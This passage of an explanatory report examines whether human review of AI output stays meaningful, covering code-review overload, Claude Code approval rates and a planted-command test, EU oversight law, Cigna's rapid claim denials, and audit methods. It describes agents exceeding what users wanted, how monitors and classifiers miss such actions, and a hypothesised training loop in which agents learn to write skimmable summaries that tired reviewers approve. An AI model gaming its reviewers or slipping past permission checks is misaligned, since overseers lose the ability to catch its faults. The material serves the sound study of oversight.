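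AI suggestions don't always save time. Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025), in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, had 410 people label excerpts from community discussions. On one dataset, people took 54 seconds per excerpt without AI suggestions and 66 to 79 seconds with suggestions from GPT-4. Part of the increase may come from an extra question about whether the suggestions were helpful. People felt more confident with the suggestions and often adopted them, which changed the final labels. The model appeared more accurate when the researchers evaluated it against these labels than against labels people had chosen by themselves.

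A developer could also let an AI do all the judging. The automated grader for *GDPval* agreed with human experts 66% of the time, nearly as often as the experts agreed with one another (71%). But in the story comparison, an AI judge preferred the story from the newer "reasoning" model in 59 of 60 pairs, while the students preferred it in 55% of their votes. All five versions of the judge that the researchers tried had the same tendency, so comparing them with one another would not have revealed it.

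## What happens when AI agents produce more than people can check?

An AI company that needs more judgments can hire more labelers, but a software company usually relies on its own programmers to review new code, and they also have code to write. A programmer submits a change as a pull request, and a colleague reads it, comments if necessary, and approves or rejects it. When agents help write the code, the number of pull requests can grow much faster than the number of people who review them.

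### One company's attempt to double its output

In June 2025, the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company told its engineers to double their productivity within a year by using AI. The company measured productivity by the number of pull requests each engineer merged into the main code per month, and it did not limit their use of its commercial AI tools. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) used the company's records to follow 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026.

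Other things changed in the same months as the announcement. To separate out AI's contribution, He et al. compared each developer's monthly output before and after that developer first used AI, then subtracted the change among colleagues whose AI use stayed the same. Suppose a developer goes from 20 pull requests a month to 28 after adopting AI, while the comparison colleagues go from 20 to 22. The developer would probably have reached 22 anyway, so the method credits AI with the increase from 22 to 28, or 27%.

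Developers chose when to adopt AI, so the method would overstate its effect if they also began working harder that month. Longer hours don't seem to explain much of the gain, since extra working days accounted for at most a fifth of it.

The average active developer opened 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026. He et al. attribute a 1.46-fold increase to developers' own use of AI. The rest of the rise occurred across all developers at once in early 2026, and the researchers can't tell how much of it came from AI. The median pull request also grew from 35 changed lines to 61, so developers didn't reach their pull request target by splitting their work into smaller pieces.

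### Where the extra pull requests went

The company's total number of pull requests grew 3.1 times, while the number of developers who reviewed them grew only 1.5 times. The share that at least one person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share that a reviewer commented on fell from 39% to 21%. The table applies these percentages to every 100 pull requests the company handled in early 2025, so the figures are approximate.

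| | Early 2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| A person reviewed it and wrote a comment | 39 | 65 |
| A person approved it without comment | 50 | 146 |
| No person reviewed it | 11 | 99 |
| Total | 100 | 310 |

People therefore commented on about two thirds more pull requests than before, even though the percentage they commented on nearly halved. There were also 1.5 times as many reviewers, so each commented on about as many pull requests as before, on average. The median reviewer commented on about three a month throughout, while the number they approved without comment roughly doubled. Reviewers seem to have had a fairly fixed amount of time for detailed review, and most of the extra pull requests were approved without comment or got no human review.

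The same would happen to the reviewer with 200 reports a day if the agents doubled their output to 400, eight of them faulty. The reviewer would still catch 0.66 faults a day by reading 47 reports at random, but the number that got through would rise from 3.3 to 7.3. A manager who looked only at the reviewer's results would see no change.

A reviewer can read code carefully, find nothing wrong and approve it without commenting. Comments may therefore have become rarer because AI-written code needed fewer corrections, but a comparison by He and colleagues makes this less likely. They compared pull requests by the same author in the same month, adjusting for size, and found that those labelled as AI-written drew about 9% more human comments than the others and took about 20% longer to get from the first human review to merging.

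Software took over much of the checking. The share of pull requests that received an automated AI review rose from about 19% to 84%, and late in the study the company began to approve some pull requests automatically. The company caught up by sending a smaller share of its code through detailed human review. At the peak, the slowest tenth of all pull requests took at least 66 hours, and this delay then fell. Among pull requests with a written human review, the minimum time for the slowest tenth rose from about 63 hours to 114 and was still around 73 in 2026.

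### Why stable revert rates don't settle the question of quality

The share of pull requests that developers reverted, or undid after merging, fell slightly. One might expect it to rise if thinner review had let many more serious faults through. He and colleagues also checked whether developers soon had to repair their AI-written code. In the one or two weeks after merging it, they were no more likely to open a bug fix in the same repository than a new feature.

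These results are evidence against a sudden collapse in quality, but much weaker evidence that quality held, because developers only revert faults they have noticed. Suppose 20 of every 1,000 merged pull requests contain a serious fault, and developers notice and revert ten of them. The revert rate is 1%. If 40 contain a serious fault and developers notice and revert only a quarter of them, the rate is still 1%, but the number of faulty pull requests left in the code triples from ten to 30. Less human review could cause developers to notice a smaller share of faults, since fewer people would know what the code does.

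Developers may also fix a fault with a new pull request and leave the old one in place. Bug fixes per developer rose 2.6-fold, compared with 1.8-fold for all pull requests. The developers may have been clearing an old backlog or repairing new AI-written mistakes, and the company's data can't distinguish the two. The follow-up check covers only repairs by the original author within two weeks, so it would miss a fault that a colleague fixed a month later.

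The study's comparison of developers doesn't help either, because all developers got automated review at about the same time, whether or not they used AI, so no group kept the old level of human review. The automated reviewers may have caught everything that people would have caught, or the silent approvals may never have caught much. The company may also have merged more faults and not yet found them. The study has no data on outages or customer-reported defects, which would help to decide between these explanations.

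### Is the same thing happening on GitHub?

In *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026) propose that independent auditors question developers about AI-written work to see whether the developers understand it. To find out how much attention people still give to such work, they analysed 2,135 public AI repositories from 224 organisations on the code-hosting site GitHub. They compared the first quarter of 2024, before coding agents were common, with October 2025 to June 2026.

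By the last quarter, 17% of pull requests carried traces of AI use, such as a coding agent's name in the record of a change. Some tools leave no trace, so the true share must be higher, and the "non-AI" group also contains AI-written code. This probably makes the two groups look more alike than they are.

People reviewed about 80% of the non-AI pull requests throughout, close to the rate in early 2024. The rate for AI pull requests was typically 8.1 percentage points lower, but this gap disappears when projects are weighted by their number of active core contributors. In June 2026, for instance, people reviewed 78.8% of non-AI and 71.2% of AI pull requests. With weighting, the figures were 78.2% and 78.1%.

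For example, suppose a project with 50 contributors reviews 80% of its 200 AI pull requests, and a project with five contributors reviews half of its 100. Together they review 210 of 300, or 70%. If each project is weighted by its number of contributors, the average is 77%, because the larger project counts ten times as much. The gap on GitHub therefore seems to come from projects that merge a lot of AI code relative to their size and review less of it. The unweighted figure is a better measure of how much AI code goes unreviewed, while the weighted one is closer to what a typical contributor would see and provides no evidence that most projects treat AI code more leniently.

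Accounts that submit very large numbers of pull requests get much less review than they used to. Bodkin and colleagues found 42 accounts that had each merged at least 300 pull requests in a single quarter. People reviewed about half of these accounts' pull requests in early 2024 but only 20% in June 2026, while the accounts' share of all merged pull requests grew from 4.7% to 15.2%. In projects active throughout the study, the share reviewed fell less, to around 40%. The researchers identified these accounts by volume alone, so some may submit routine updates that need little checking.

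Reviewers also wrote fewer comments per thousand changed lines in the pull requests they reviewed. The rate fell from 3.96 in early 2024 to 1.82 for non-AI pull requests and 1.44 for AI ones by June 2026. Much of the drop came from pull requests getting larger. The average reviewed non-AI pull request grew from about 370 lines to 600, so comments per pull request fell less steeply, from about 1.4 to 1.1. AI pull requests also averaged about 1.1 comments.

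Human coverage held up far better on GitHub than at the company, at least outside the high-volume accounts. One likely reason is that the company had a target for merged pull requests and deliberately merged many of them without human review. In both settings, people commented on a smaller share of the code than before.

### Reviewers who can't keep up

For *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices*, Newman, Bird and colleagues (2026) interviewed 24 developers at a large multinational company, most of whom had the heaviest review loads in two large projects, and then surveyed 2,590 others. All 24 interviewees described trouble keeping up. Among survey respondents who could compare, 56% said keeping up had become harder since AI-assisted coding began, 22% said it had become easier, and the rest reported no change. The table shows how often respondents now encounter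 particular problems.

| Problem | More often | Less often |
|---|---|---|
| The pull request was too large | 60% | 13% |
| The author could not explain a change | 49% | 26% |
| The review was less thorough than the reviewer wanted | 47% | 19% |
| The reviewer felt pressure to go faster | 42% | 13% |
| The code was subtly wrong | 40% | 26% |

One interviewee said colleagues "want an approval, they don't want a review". Another described an AI-written change that fixed one problem but broke how nearly everyone would view their mail. The team realised this only after merging the change.

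AI also makes it harder for reviewers to decide which code to check closely. Reviewers used to spend less time on the work of colleagues who rarely made mistakes, but a colleague's record is a poor guide if the reviewer doesn't know whether that person wrote the code or even read it before submitting it. One interviewee felt that every pull request now needed as much scrutiny as an intern's.

Most respondents thought that AI tools had improved the quality of their reviews (78%) and made them faster (68%). But people who used AI for review reported slightly more trouble keeping up than those who didn't, probably because those with the longest queues have the most reason to try it. These are the opinions of the 9% of invited developers who responded, and those with strong feelings about review may have been more likely to do so. The falling number of comments may also have a more favourable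 explanation. Of the respondents, 71% said their reviews now concentrate on higher-level matters such as design, and reviewers who leave small errors to software may write fewer comments.

Pull request authors can take on some of this burden. Rahman, Alam and colleagues (2026) surveyed 239 practitioners in 31 countries for *Who Pays the Review Cost?* Most did not object to AI-written pull requests as such. They wanted a limited change, a reason for it, evidence of testing, and a person who would answer questions and maintain the code. If these are missing, the reviewer has to do the work the author skipped. This probably explains part of the extra time that AI-written pull requests spent in review at the company with the target.

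### When an agent asks for permission

A pull request arrives after the work is done, but many agents also ask for approval along the way. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, used to ask by default before it ran a command or changed a file. In March 2026, Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reported that users approved 93% of these requests. By August the figure was 97%, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Anthropic sees this as a sign of approval fatigue, in which people who get many requests start approving them without reading them.

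A high approval rate is weak evidence of this on its own, because most requests may deserve approval. The rate depends on three things:

approval rate = 1 − b × h − (1 − b) × f

Here b is the share of requests that are bad, h is the share of bad requests that the user rejects, and f is the share of good requests that the user rejects. The table shows three imaginary users who each approve 97% of requests.

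| User | Bad requests | Bad requests rejected | Good requests rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3% | 100% | 0% |
| B | 10% | 30% | 0% |
| C | 1% | 14% | 2.9% |

User A makes no mistakes. User B approves seven bad requests in every 100. User C rejects good requests about as often as User A rejects bad ones, and approves nearly all the bad ones. The rise from 93% to 97% is equally ambiguous, since the agent may have made fewer bad requests or the mix of users may have changed.

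Anthropic also reports that users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code proposes, so they don't approve everything out of habit. But people may reject a plan because they would prefer a different approach, whereas they would find little to disagree with in a request to list the files in a folder. The comparison would be more informative if somebody had counted how many of the plans and commands were bad.

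The approval rate also leaves out people who have stopped answering requests. In June 2026, nearly half of the active users of Claude Code's command-line version had set up rules that let certain shell commands run without approval. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks off. If the most tired users no longer see requests, the 97% figure understates how much goes through unread.

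Skimming can be a sensible choice. If reading and checking a request takes about 68 seconds, as estimated earlier, 100 requests a day would take nearly two hours. If one in 1,000 were dangerous, the user would spend about 19 hours on checks per dangerous request. Someone with good backups might reasonably accept the risk of missing one, but someone working on a hospital's patient database should not.

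### Anthropic's test with planted commands

A planted command gives more direct evidence, because the researchers know that the user should reject it. Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor to work in an environment set up for the study. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not which behaviour was being studied. Partway through each session, one permission request showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Only the displayed text changed, so approving it did no harm.

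The testers rejected the dangerous command in 143 of 1,053 cases (13.6%). A classifier, an AI model that automatically allows or blocks commands, blocked 937 of the same commands (89%). Anthropic also reports the overlap between the two, so we can work out the full comparison.

| | Classifier blocked it | Classifier allowed it |
|---|---|---|
| Person rejected it | 137 | 6 |
| Person approved it | 800 | 110 |

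Using both checks would have stopped 943 commands, only six more than the classifier alone. People caught about 5% of the commands the classifier missed, below their overall rate, so those commands were probably harder to recognise as dangerous.

The testers rejected about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session, but only about 5% after 50 or more requests. Approval fatigue could explain the drop, but each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the figures compare different people. Careless testers may click faster and so be more likely to reach 50 requests. The later group would then contain more of them, and the rejection rate would fall even if nobody's attention had faded. Anthropic does not say whether it chose the timing of the dangerous command at random.

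People may have been less careful in the test than they would be at work, because they were not using their own files and may have assumed that nothing in a test environment could do real damage. On the other hand, people who know they are being evaluated may take more care than usual. The 13.6% figure is good evidence that many people approve obviously dangerous commands, but it doesn't measure how often an engineer would approve one on a company's live system.

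We also need to know how often each side blocked harmless commands, since a classifier that blocked everything would have scored 100%. Anthropic doesn't report this for the test. In an earlier evaluation, Anthropic found that the classifier blocked only 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions by its own employees' agents, but missed 17% of 52 real cases in which an agent had gone further than its user wanted. With so few cases, the true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier had detected the danger but wrongly classified it as something the user had agreed to.

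Anthropic has a commercial interest in the result. It published the test in the announcement that made automatic approval the default for most subscribers, and it promotes the feature partly by saying that business users who adopt it ship about 25% more pull requests. That interest is no reason to doubt the counts, but the company commissioned the test and decided what to report. Its advice is more cautious than the headline comparison. Anthropic wrote in March that the classifier was arguably a step backwards for people who carefully check every action, and in August it still recommended human review for high-stakes changes to live systems.

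Anthropic also compared manual and automatic approval in real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. An AI grader found serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for in 6.3% of the manual sessions and 2.4% of the automatic ones. Users chose the mode themselves, so people who approved manually may have been doing riskier work. The comparison covers only flagged sessions, so it doesn't show how often harm occurs in either mode overall.

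### Why people did better in another experiment

In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026), participants supervised a simulated day of 18 agent actions, seven of which went beyond what the agent was supposed to do. When the system asked about each action, participants approved 40.3% of these seven and rejected about 60%, more than four times the rejection rate in Anthropic's test.

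The two experiments differ in many ways, but the number and mix of requests probably matter. Nearly two in five actions in the simulated day were bad, whereas Anthropic's testers saw one planted command among what could be 50 or more ordinary requests. Rare targets are easier to miss, and real work is closer to Anthropic's test in this respect. Even with only 18 actions to check, participants in the simulated day let two in five of the bad ones through.

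One group first wrote rules about which actions the agent could take alone and which it had to ask about. They approved 66.8% of the bad actions that came to them for a decision. People may relax after setting up rules, but the experiment can't show this because participants' own choices determined which actions they saw.

### How developers decide what to approve

In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115 about permission requests. About 48% of those who answered the permission questions said they read requests carefully, 34% said they skim them and 21% said they approve by default. A third said they had become less careful over time, and the true share may be higher, since people don't always notice their own habits.

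Most of them vary their attention according to the request. About 77% check more carefully when an agent asks to write or delete something or to gain extra privileges, and 64% do so when a request is unexpected. Nearly everyone is more willing to let an agent read files than change them, and more than half would never give it full administrator access. If people really do vary their attention this way, they could approve 97% of requests, skim most of them and still stop the dangerous ones.

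Anthropic's result suggests that this often fails in practice. Most testers approved the planted commands, even though they were clearly dangerous and the kind of request that people say they check. The environment may be part of the explanation, because 82% of the respondents to Salerno and colleagues said they were more likely to grant permission in a controlled or isolated setting. But a reviewer also has to look at a request long enough to notice that it is unusual, and one interviewee complained of having to click something every ten seconds.

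### Requests that don't say enough

More attention would not always help. Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, studied 290 public reports of AI agents misusing files, including deleted home directories and leaked passwords. Problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 reports, the user had let the agent act without asking, and in 31, the agent's request for approval didn't give the user enough information to judge it. Six reports involved both problems.

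An agent may ask to run "python3 setup.py", a common way to install a program. The command runs whatever code the file contains, so the request looks the same whether the file installs the program or steals a password. To find out, a user would have to open the file and perhaps others that it calls. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) found that most approval requests in commercial products show a one-line command like this, which tells the user less than a plan or a list of proposed file changes would.

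The 290 reports can't show how common such failures are, because people seldom complain publicly when they reject a bad command in time. But they do show that a reviewer can read every word of a request and still lack the knowledge to judge it. An organisation whose staff approve 97% of requests should therefore look at the information in the requests as well as their number.

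## How can one tell whether a review was meaningful?

The approval record for an AI report looks the same whether the reviewer spent ten minutes on the report or clicked without reading it. To tell the difference, an organisation needs evidence of how the reviewer worked. EU law requires meaningful review for some AI systems but doesn't specify how to measure it.

### What EU law requires

The EU AI Act classes many AI systems used in hiring, education and credit assessment as high-risk. Article 14 requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Mitchell and colleagues list what overseers must be able to do, including watching for anomalies, guarding against automation bias, interpreting the system's outputs, and overriding or reversing them.

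These duties were originally due to apply from 2 August 2026. An amendment that took effect in July 2026 moved the date to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems, according to National Law Review. The new date for AI built into products is 2 August 2028, according to Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act* (2026).

Article 14 sets no reading rate or minimum time. Its most specific rule covers systems that identify people remotely, for example by their faces. At least two competent people must usually confirm a match before anyone acts on it, but the rule doesn't prevent both from confirming it in a second. Technical standards, which the EU's standards committee has yet to publish, may add more detail.

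The GDPR, the EU's data-protection law, restricts decisions that a computer makes alone if they have legal or similarly serious effects on a person. Under guidelines that European data-protection authorities adopted in 2018, a company can't avoid this restriction by having an employee click "approve" on every decision. The guidelines require meaningful involvement by someone who has the authority and competence to change the decision and who considers all the relevant data. This must take some time, but the guidelines don't specify how much.

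### 1.2 seconds per claim

The simplest check compares the time a reviewer spent on an item with the time needed to read it. In March 2023, ProPublica reported, based on internal records, that doctors at the US health insurer Cigna had denied more than 300,000 claims over two months in 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. A system called PxDx flagged claims where the treatment didn't match a list of approved diagnoses, and the doctors then signed these denials in batches.

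At 1.2 seconds each, the 300,000 denials would have taken 100 hours of doctors' time in total. A person reading at 238 words per minute gets through about five words in 1.2 seconds, so no doctor could have read the patients' files at that speed. Former employees said the doctors never opened them.

The review time alone doesn't show that the denials were wrong. If the list of approved diagnoses was right, reading the file might seldom have changed the result, though it probably would have in at least one case. Cigna refused to pay for a patient's $350 vitamin D test, and a second Cigna doctor upheld the refusal. An outside reviewer then found the test justified because it had confirmed a vitamin D deficiency. Cigna called ProPublica's reporting "biased and incomplete" and said it had created the system to speed up payments.

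Patients sued Cigna in July 2023. The US District Court for the Eastern District of California let part of the case continue in its *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants' Motion to Dismiss* (2025). The patients' insurance plans promised that a medical director would decide whether care was necessary. The judge ruled that letting an algorithm decide while a medical director "pushes the button" conflicts with that promise. The judge also wrote that, on the patients' account, doctors who spent 1.2 seconds on each request could not even oversee the algorithm.

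At that stage a court assumes the allegations are true, so the ruling doesn't establish that Cigna broke the law or that the 1.2-second figure is correct. The judge also accepted Cigna's evidence that three of the six patients had never had a claim go through PxDx. In its formal answer, Cigna (2025) denied that PxDx is an "algorithm" and that its decisions on the patients' claims violated federal benefits law. The case is still open. In their *Joint Stipulation* (2026), filed in August, the two sides proposed arguing until March 2027 over whether the case can proceed as a class action. An earlier order set the trial for November 2027.

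Cigna's average review time was so short that the reviews were almost certainly not meaningful, but most averages are less clear. A reviewer who averages five minutes per report may have spent ten minutes on half of them and a few seconds on the rest. Counting the reviews that were too short is more useful. A 1,200-word report takes about two and a half minutes to read even at the skimming speed of the medical students described earlier, so a reviewer who approves one in 40 seconds has almost certainly not read it all. A long review time is much weaker evidence that the report was read, because the reviewer may have left the page open.

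Mitchell and colleagues also suggest checking whether review times rise when the agent's work becomes more complex. They warn that such measures are a form of workplace surveillance and tend to become less reliable once people are judged by them. Managers can also use the same records to demand faster work. *A Doctor at Cigna Said Her Bosses Pressured Her* (Rucker and Armstrong, 2024) reports that Cigna tracked every minute its doctors spent on cases. One of them, Debby Day, said her bosses told her to speed up or risk losing her job. Day had been catching errors in the files, one of which listed a newborn's mother as the patient.

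### Comments, overrides and appeals

The share of approvals without a comment is easy to measure, and it rose sharply at the software company that told its engineers to double their output. But approving without a comment doesn't prove that a reviewer was careless, and a reviewer whose manager counts comments can easily write trivial ones. Mitchell and colleagues propose tracking whether reviewers ask for more information when the stakes rise. That seems harder to fake, though a good report may already contain everything the reviewer needs.

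The override rate is the share of the AI's decisions that the reviewer rejects or changes. A fall over several months is as ambiguous as the rise in Claude Code's approval rate. A fall within a single shift is more informative, since the agent is unlikely to improve between morning and afternoon. But if faults are rare, there may be too few overrides to compare. The example reviewer catches 0.66 faults a day, which over 20 working days comes to about 13, or roughly three for each hour of the shift.

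An organisation can also count how often somebody later overturns the reviewer's decision. The count depends heavily on who complains. Cigna expected only 5% of patients to appeal a PxDx denial, which would be 15,000 of the 300,000 denials. Even if half of those appeals succeeded, the overturn rate would be 2.5%, however many of the other 285,000 denials were wrong. Appeals are even less useful for finding faulty reports that a reviewer approved, because often nobody knows there is anything to appeal.

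A second person could recheck a random sample of approved reports, but this is slow. If the example reviewer misses 30% of faults, about one in 164 of the reports they approve is faulty. A second person who noticed every fault would have to read for nearly 14 hours, on average, to find one.

### Planting faults on purpose

Planting faults is quicker, because the organisation knows where they are. The method resembles the known-answer items used to check labelers, but here the faults are hidden in ordinary work. Suppose the example reviewer gets one report with a planted fault each day and catches 14 out of 20. That is 70%, but a reviewer who really catches half of all faults could get the same score by luck. A standard formula, the Wilson interval, gives the range of plausible rates:

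(p + z²/2n ± z × √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) ÷ (1 + z²/n)

Here p is the share of planted faults the reviewer caught (0.7), n is the number planted (20), and z is 1.96 for a 95% interval. The reviewer's true catch rate could plausibly be anywhere from 48% to 85%.

| Planted faults | Caught | 95% interval | Working days at one a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 14 | 48–85% | 20 |
| 80 | 56 | 59–79% | 80 |
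| 320 | 224 | 65–75% | 320 |

Halving the width of the interval takes about four times as many faults. Measuring one person to within five percentage points would take more than a year of work. An organisation with 16 reviewers could plant 320 faults in 20 days, but it would learn the team's average and little about each person.

The same test gives an estimate of how many real faults got through. In those 20 days, the reviewer finds about 13 real faults. If they catch real faults as often as planted ones, the reports they read contained 13 ÷ 0.7, or about 19, so the reviewer missed about six. Across the interval, the number missed could be from two to 14. The reports that nobody read would contain about 60 more.

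These estimates are too optimistic if the planted faults are easier to spot than real ones. The organisation also has to count how many sound reports the reviewer flags, since a reviewer who rejected every report would catch all 20. It must remove each planted fault before anybody acts on the report.

Mitchell and colleagues call missed planted faults direct evidence of degraded judgement and suggest using them to trigger a break, a change of task or retraining. A single miss is too weak a reason, because a reviewer who steadily catches 70% of faults will miss at least one in 83% of weeks if five are planted each week. Three misses in a row would be a better trigger, since the same reviewer would miss all of a given three consecutive faults less than 3% of the time.

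### Asking the reviewer

An organisation could also ask reviewers a comprehension question about each item they approve. In the earlier example of an agent that wanted to delete a backup, a good question would be what happens to the customer invoices. A reviewer who can't answer has not understood the request, but one who can may still have made a bad decision or overlooked an invented figure. Adding a 30-second question to each report would also reduce the number the example reviewer finishes in a day from 47 to 43.

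Workload scales ask how hard the work felt. The best known is the NASA Task Load Index (NASA-TLX), which the US space agency developed in the 1980s. People rate a task from 0 to 100 on mental demand, physical demand, time pressure, effort, frustration and how well they think they did. In the original version, they also compare the six in pairs to show which mattered most:

workload = sum of (weight × rating) ÷ 15

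Each weight is the number of times the person chose that item in the 15 comparisons. Many researchers skip the weighting and average the six ratings.

A manager could use the time-pressure rating to notice that reports are arriving too fast, before anybody misses a serious fault. But the scale doesn't measure how well people review. Somebody who approves everything unread might give low ratings for effort and time pressure, just like somebody whose reports are easy to check.

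### Comprehension audits

A short quiz may be enough for one report, but it can't show whether people understand months of work by hundreds of agents. Bodkin and colleagues therefore propose comprehension audits for companies that build the most advanced AI systems. They quote OpenAI researcher Daniel Selsam, who wrote, "I myself barely look at raw code anymore."

The proposal builds on a 2026 position paper by Lin and colleagues, who argue that oversight becomes meaningless below a minimum level of human understanding. They suggest regularly testing people without AI help to see whether they are above this level. According to Bodkin and colleagues, Lin and colleagues don't say how an AI company should run such tests or what should stop if somebody fails.

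In a comprehension audit, independent auditors choose a piece of research or development, such as an experiment or a change to how the company trains a model. The auditors question the people who directed the work and accepted the results, even if AI agents did nearly all of it. The audit resembles an oral exam and lasts up to about 90 minutes. Those questioned can use AI to find and display their work but not to answer questions. For each important aspect of the work, at least one of them must be able to answer, though no single person has to know everything.

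How much they must understand depends on the subject:

| Depth | What it applies to |
|---|---|
| Deep understanding | The design, how the software behaves, and how and why the team made its decisions |
| Familiarity | The main findings and the analysis of results |
| Limited understanding | The inner workings of AI models and the root causes of their behaviour |

The third level keeps the test realistic, because nobody can yet fully explain why a large AI model behaves as it does. The auditors assess what people understood when they approved the work, so anything they learned the night before the meeting shouldn't count.

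The audit ends in a pass, a conditional pass with a deadline for filling the gaps, or a failure. After a failure, the team has to stop developing that work. The company also can't release any system that depends on it, even for internal use, until the auditors confirm the team has fixed the problem. Repeated failures would suspend the whole unit's permission to release anything and force the company to withdraw affected releases.

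Auditors would check only a sample. If a share f of all work would fail, the chance that n randomly chosen audits include at least one failure is:

1 − (1 − f)ⁿ

If a quarter of the work would fail an audit, 17 audits have a 99% chance of including a failure. If a tenth would fail, 22 audits have a 90% chance. This assumes that auditors always recognise a lack of understanding. If they recognise it four times out of five, the 90% chance drops to 84%.

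One objection is the time required. Bodkin and colleagues estimate that a pilot with 22 audits would take about 1,000 hours of auditors' time, or about 45 hours per audit, and 150 hours of company staff time, not counting setting up the auditors' access. A company that spends billions on AI may be able to afford this, but it would be far too much for checking individual reports or pull requests.

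Teams could also try to game the audit by cramming, rehearsing answers or secretly using AI. Short notice and follow-up questions should make this harder. Bodkin and colleagues also want companies not to punish individuals for a failed audit, so that people have less reason to cheat. But a failure can delay a release, so the team and its managers have a strong reason to want a pass. Auditors who depend on the company for money or access may also want the team to pass.

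The most serious weakness is that nobody has tried the audit. Bodkin and colleagues accept that if a pilot found no gaps in understanding, this could mean either that the staff understood their work or that the audit couldn't detect the gaps. It would also be unclear whether teams that pass let fewer faults through. Planting faults in the work of teams that passed and teams that failed would help answer that.

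### Does reviewing AI wear people down?

All these measures could show a reviewer getting worse without explaining why. Mitchell and colleagues argue that part of the cause is how companies design and use agents. When an agent does most of a task, its user gets less practice and is less aware of what is going on, but still has to step in when something unusual happens, which is when skill and awareness matter most. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described this problem in 1983 as an irony of automation.

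Training could make the problem worse if a developer treats each approval as a sign of good work. An agent may then learn to write confident, easily skimmed summaries, because tired reviewers approve them. Those summaries make it easier to approve without checking, and the resulting approvals go back into training. This mechanism is plausible and fits the finding that training on human judgments made a model better at convincing people of wrong answers, but Mitchell and colleagues don't show that it has happened with agents.

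Their evidence on skill loss comes mostly from people who use AI for a task. One study they cite followed doctors in Poland who perform colonoscopies. Before their clinics introduced AI assistance, the doctors found growths that can turn into cancer in 28% of examinations. Afterwards, they found them in 22% of the examinations they did without AI. The study was observational, so the patients or the doctors' workload may also have changed. Another study found weaker brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with a language model, but they may just have been making less effort at the time.

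The evidence is stronger for programmers. In randomised experiments by Shen and Tamkin, which Bodkin and colleagues cite, people who used AI while learning a new programming library understood it less well and were worse at reading and debugging code. A reviewer needs these skills. But the participants were learning something new, and an experienced reviewer may lose skills much more slowly. A company could find out by tracking how many planted faults its reviewers catch over a year or two.

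Mitchell and colleagues also respond to the objection that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. They argue that a search engine gives people a page to evaluate, while an agent asks them to authorise actions in a plan that is already under way. This is a good reason to expect adaptation to be harder, but it doesn't show that people can't adapt.

The paper recommends several changes to the interface:

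- Reviewers record their own view before they see the agent's recommendation.
- At important moments, the agent asks a question such as what evidence would change the reviewer's mind.
- Before a consequential action, the agent offers several options instead of a single one to accept or reject.
- The agent finishes a logical unit of work and shows all the changes together, so that the reviewer can judge related actions at once.
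- Software checks whatever doesn't need human judgement.

Employers would add breaks, changes of task and regular practice without AI. They would also drop targets that reward people for approving more.

Some of these changes take up review time. If the example reviewer spent one minute per report writing down a view first, they would finish 39 reports a day instead of 47, the same loss as if one report in six had planted faults. Reviewers may also dislike the extra effort. Mitchell and colleagues cite early evidence that people prefer systems that let them rely on AI too much.

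### A right answer from the wrong method

Even a careful reviewer can miss a fault if they see only the finished result. *The Oversight Fallacy* (Passi and Singh, 2026), a report for the research institute Data & Society, describes a computational biology laboratory that tests AI agents on ordinary research tasks. In one task, an agent had to compare how fast fruit flies moved with a light on and off. It should have calculated an average for each fly and then averaged across the group, but it used one fly to represent them all.

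That fly happened to move at close to the average speed, so the agent's answer fell within the accepted range and passed. If three flies move at 4, 10 and 16 millimetres a second, an agent that measures only the second gets the correct average of 10. The researchers noticed the mistake only when they examined how the agent had worked. A reviewer who saw only the answer could have spent an hour on it, understood it fully and still approved it.

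Another possible error was even harder to see. Some programming languages count from zero and others from one, so an agent that moves data between them can shift every label by one video frame. The program still runs normally, but each label describes the wrong moment. The lead researcher used a simple graph to check that a fly's left and right legs alternated, as they do when it walks. This check quickly reveals some serious errors, but it could easily miss a shift of one frame.

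Reading everything the agents did is rarely practical. Passi and Singh cite a test where five agents exchanged 90 messages to answer a trivia question about the birthplaces of US presidents. The messages totaled 7,230 words, which would take half an hour to read. Passi and Singh recommend letting reviewers click on part of a result to see the steps that produced it. In the fruit fly task, a reviewer who clicked on the average could have seen that it came from a single fly.

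## Does slowing the AI down help?

Slowing an AI down can mean three things. A chat window can show text more slowly. An operator can cap the number of unreviewed reports, so that the agents stop when they reach the limit. An agent can pause before a step that would be hard to undo, such as deleting a database. Slower text doesn't change how much there is to review, but a cap does. A pause mainly changes when the agent acts.

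### Matching the text to the reader

Xiao and Yang designed a chat service that saves computing power by slowing down for difficult text. When the service is busy, it can send words more slowly to somebody reading about monetary policy and more quickly to somebody reading a pasta recipe.

The service first estimates how hard each passage is to read. One version uses the Gunning Fog index. In the other, the language model scores its own passage from 1 (hardest) to 10 (easiest), and the software removes the score before showing the passage to the reader.

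The service then divides its total speed among the readers:

reader's share = ½ × (reader's score ÷ sum of all scores) + ½ × (1 ÷ number of readers)

Suppose the AI can write 12 words a second for two readers, whose passages score 3 and 9. An equal split would give each reader six words a second (360 wpm). The formula gives the reader of the harder passage 4.5 words a second (270 wpm) and the other reader 7.5 (450 wpm).

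To find out how fast people want text to arrive, Xiao and Yang had them watch it stream and say at each pause whether they would prefer it faster or slower. The speed changed by two words a second at first, and the size of the change halved whenever a person reversed direction. After seven adjustments, people could accept the current speed as their own reading speed. Xiao and Yang then fitted a curve to the chosen speeds and used it to calculate how fast a passage must stream to satisfy a given share of readers:

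speed = exp(μ + z × σ)
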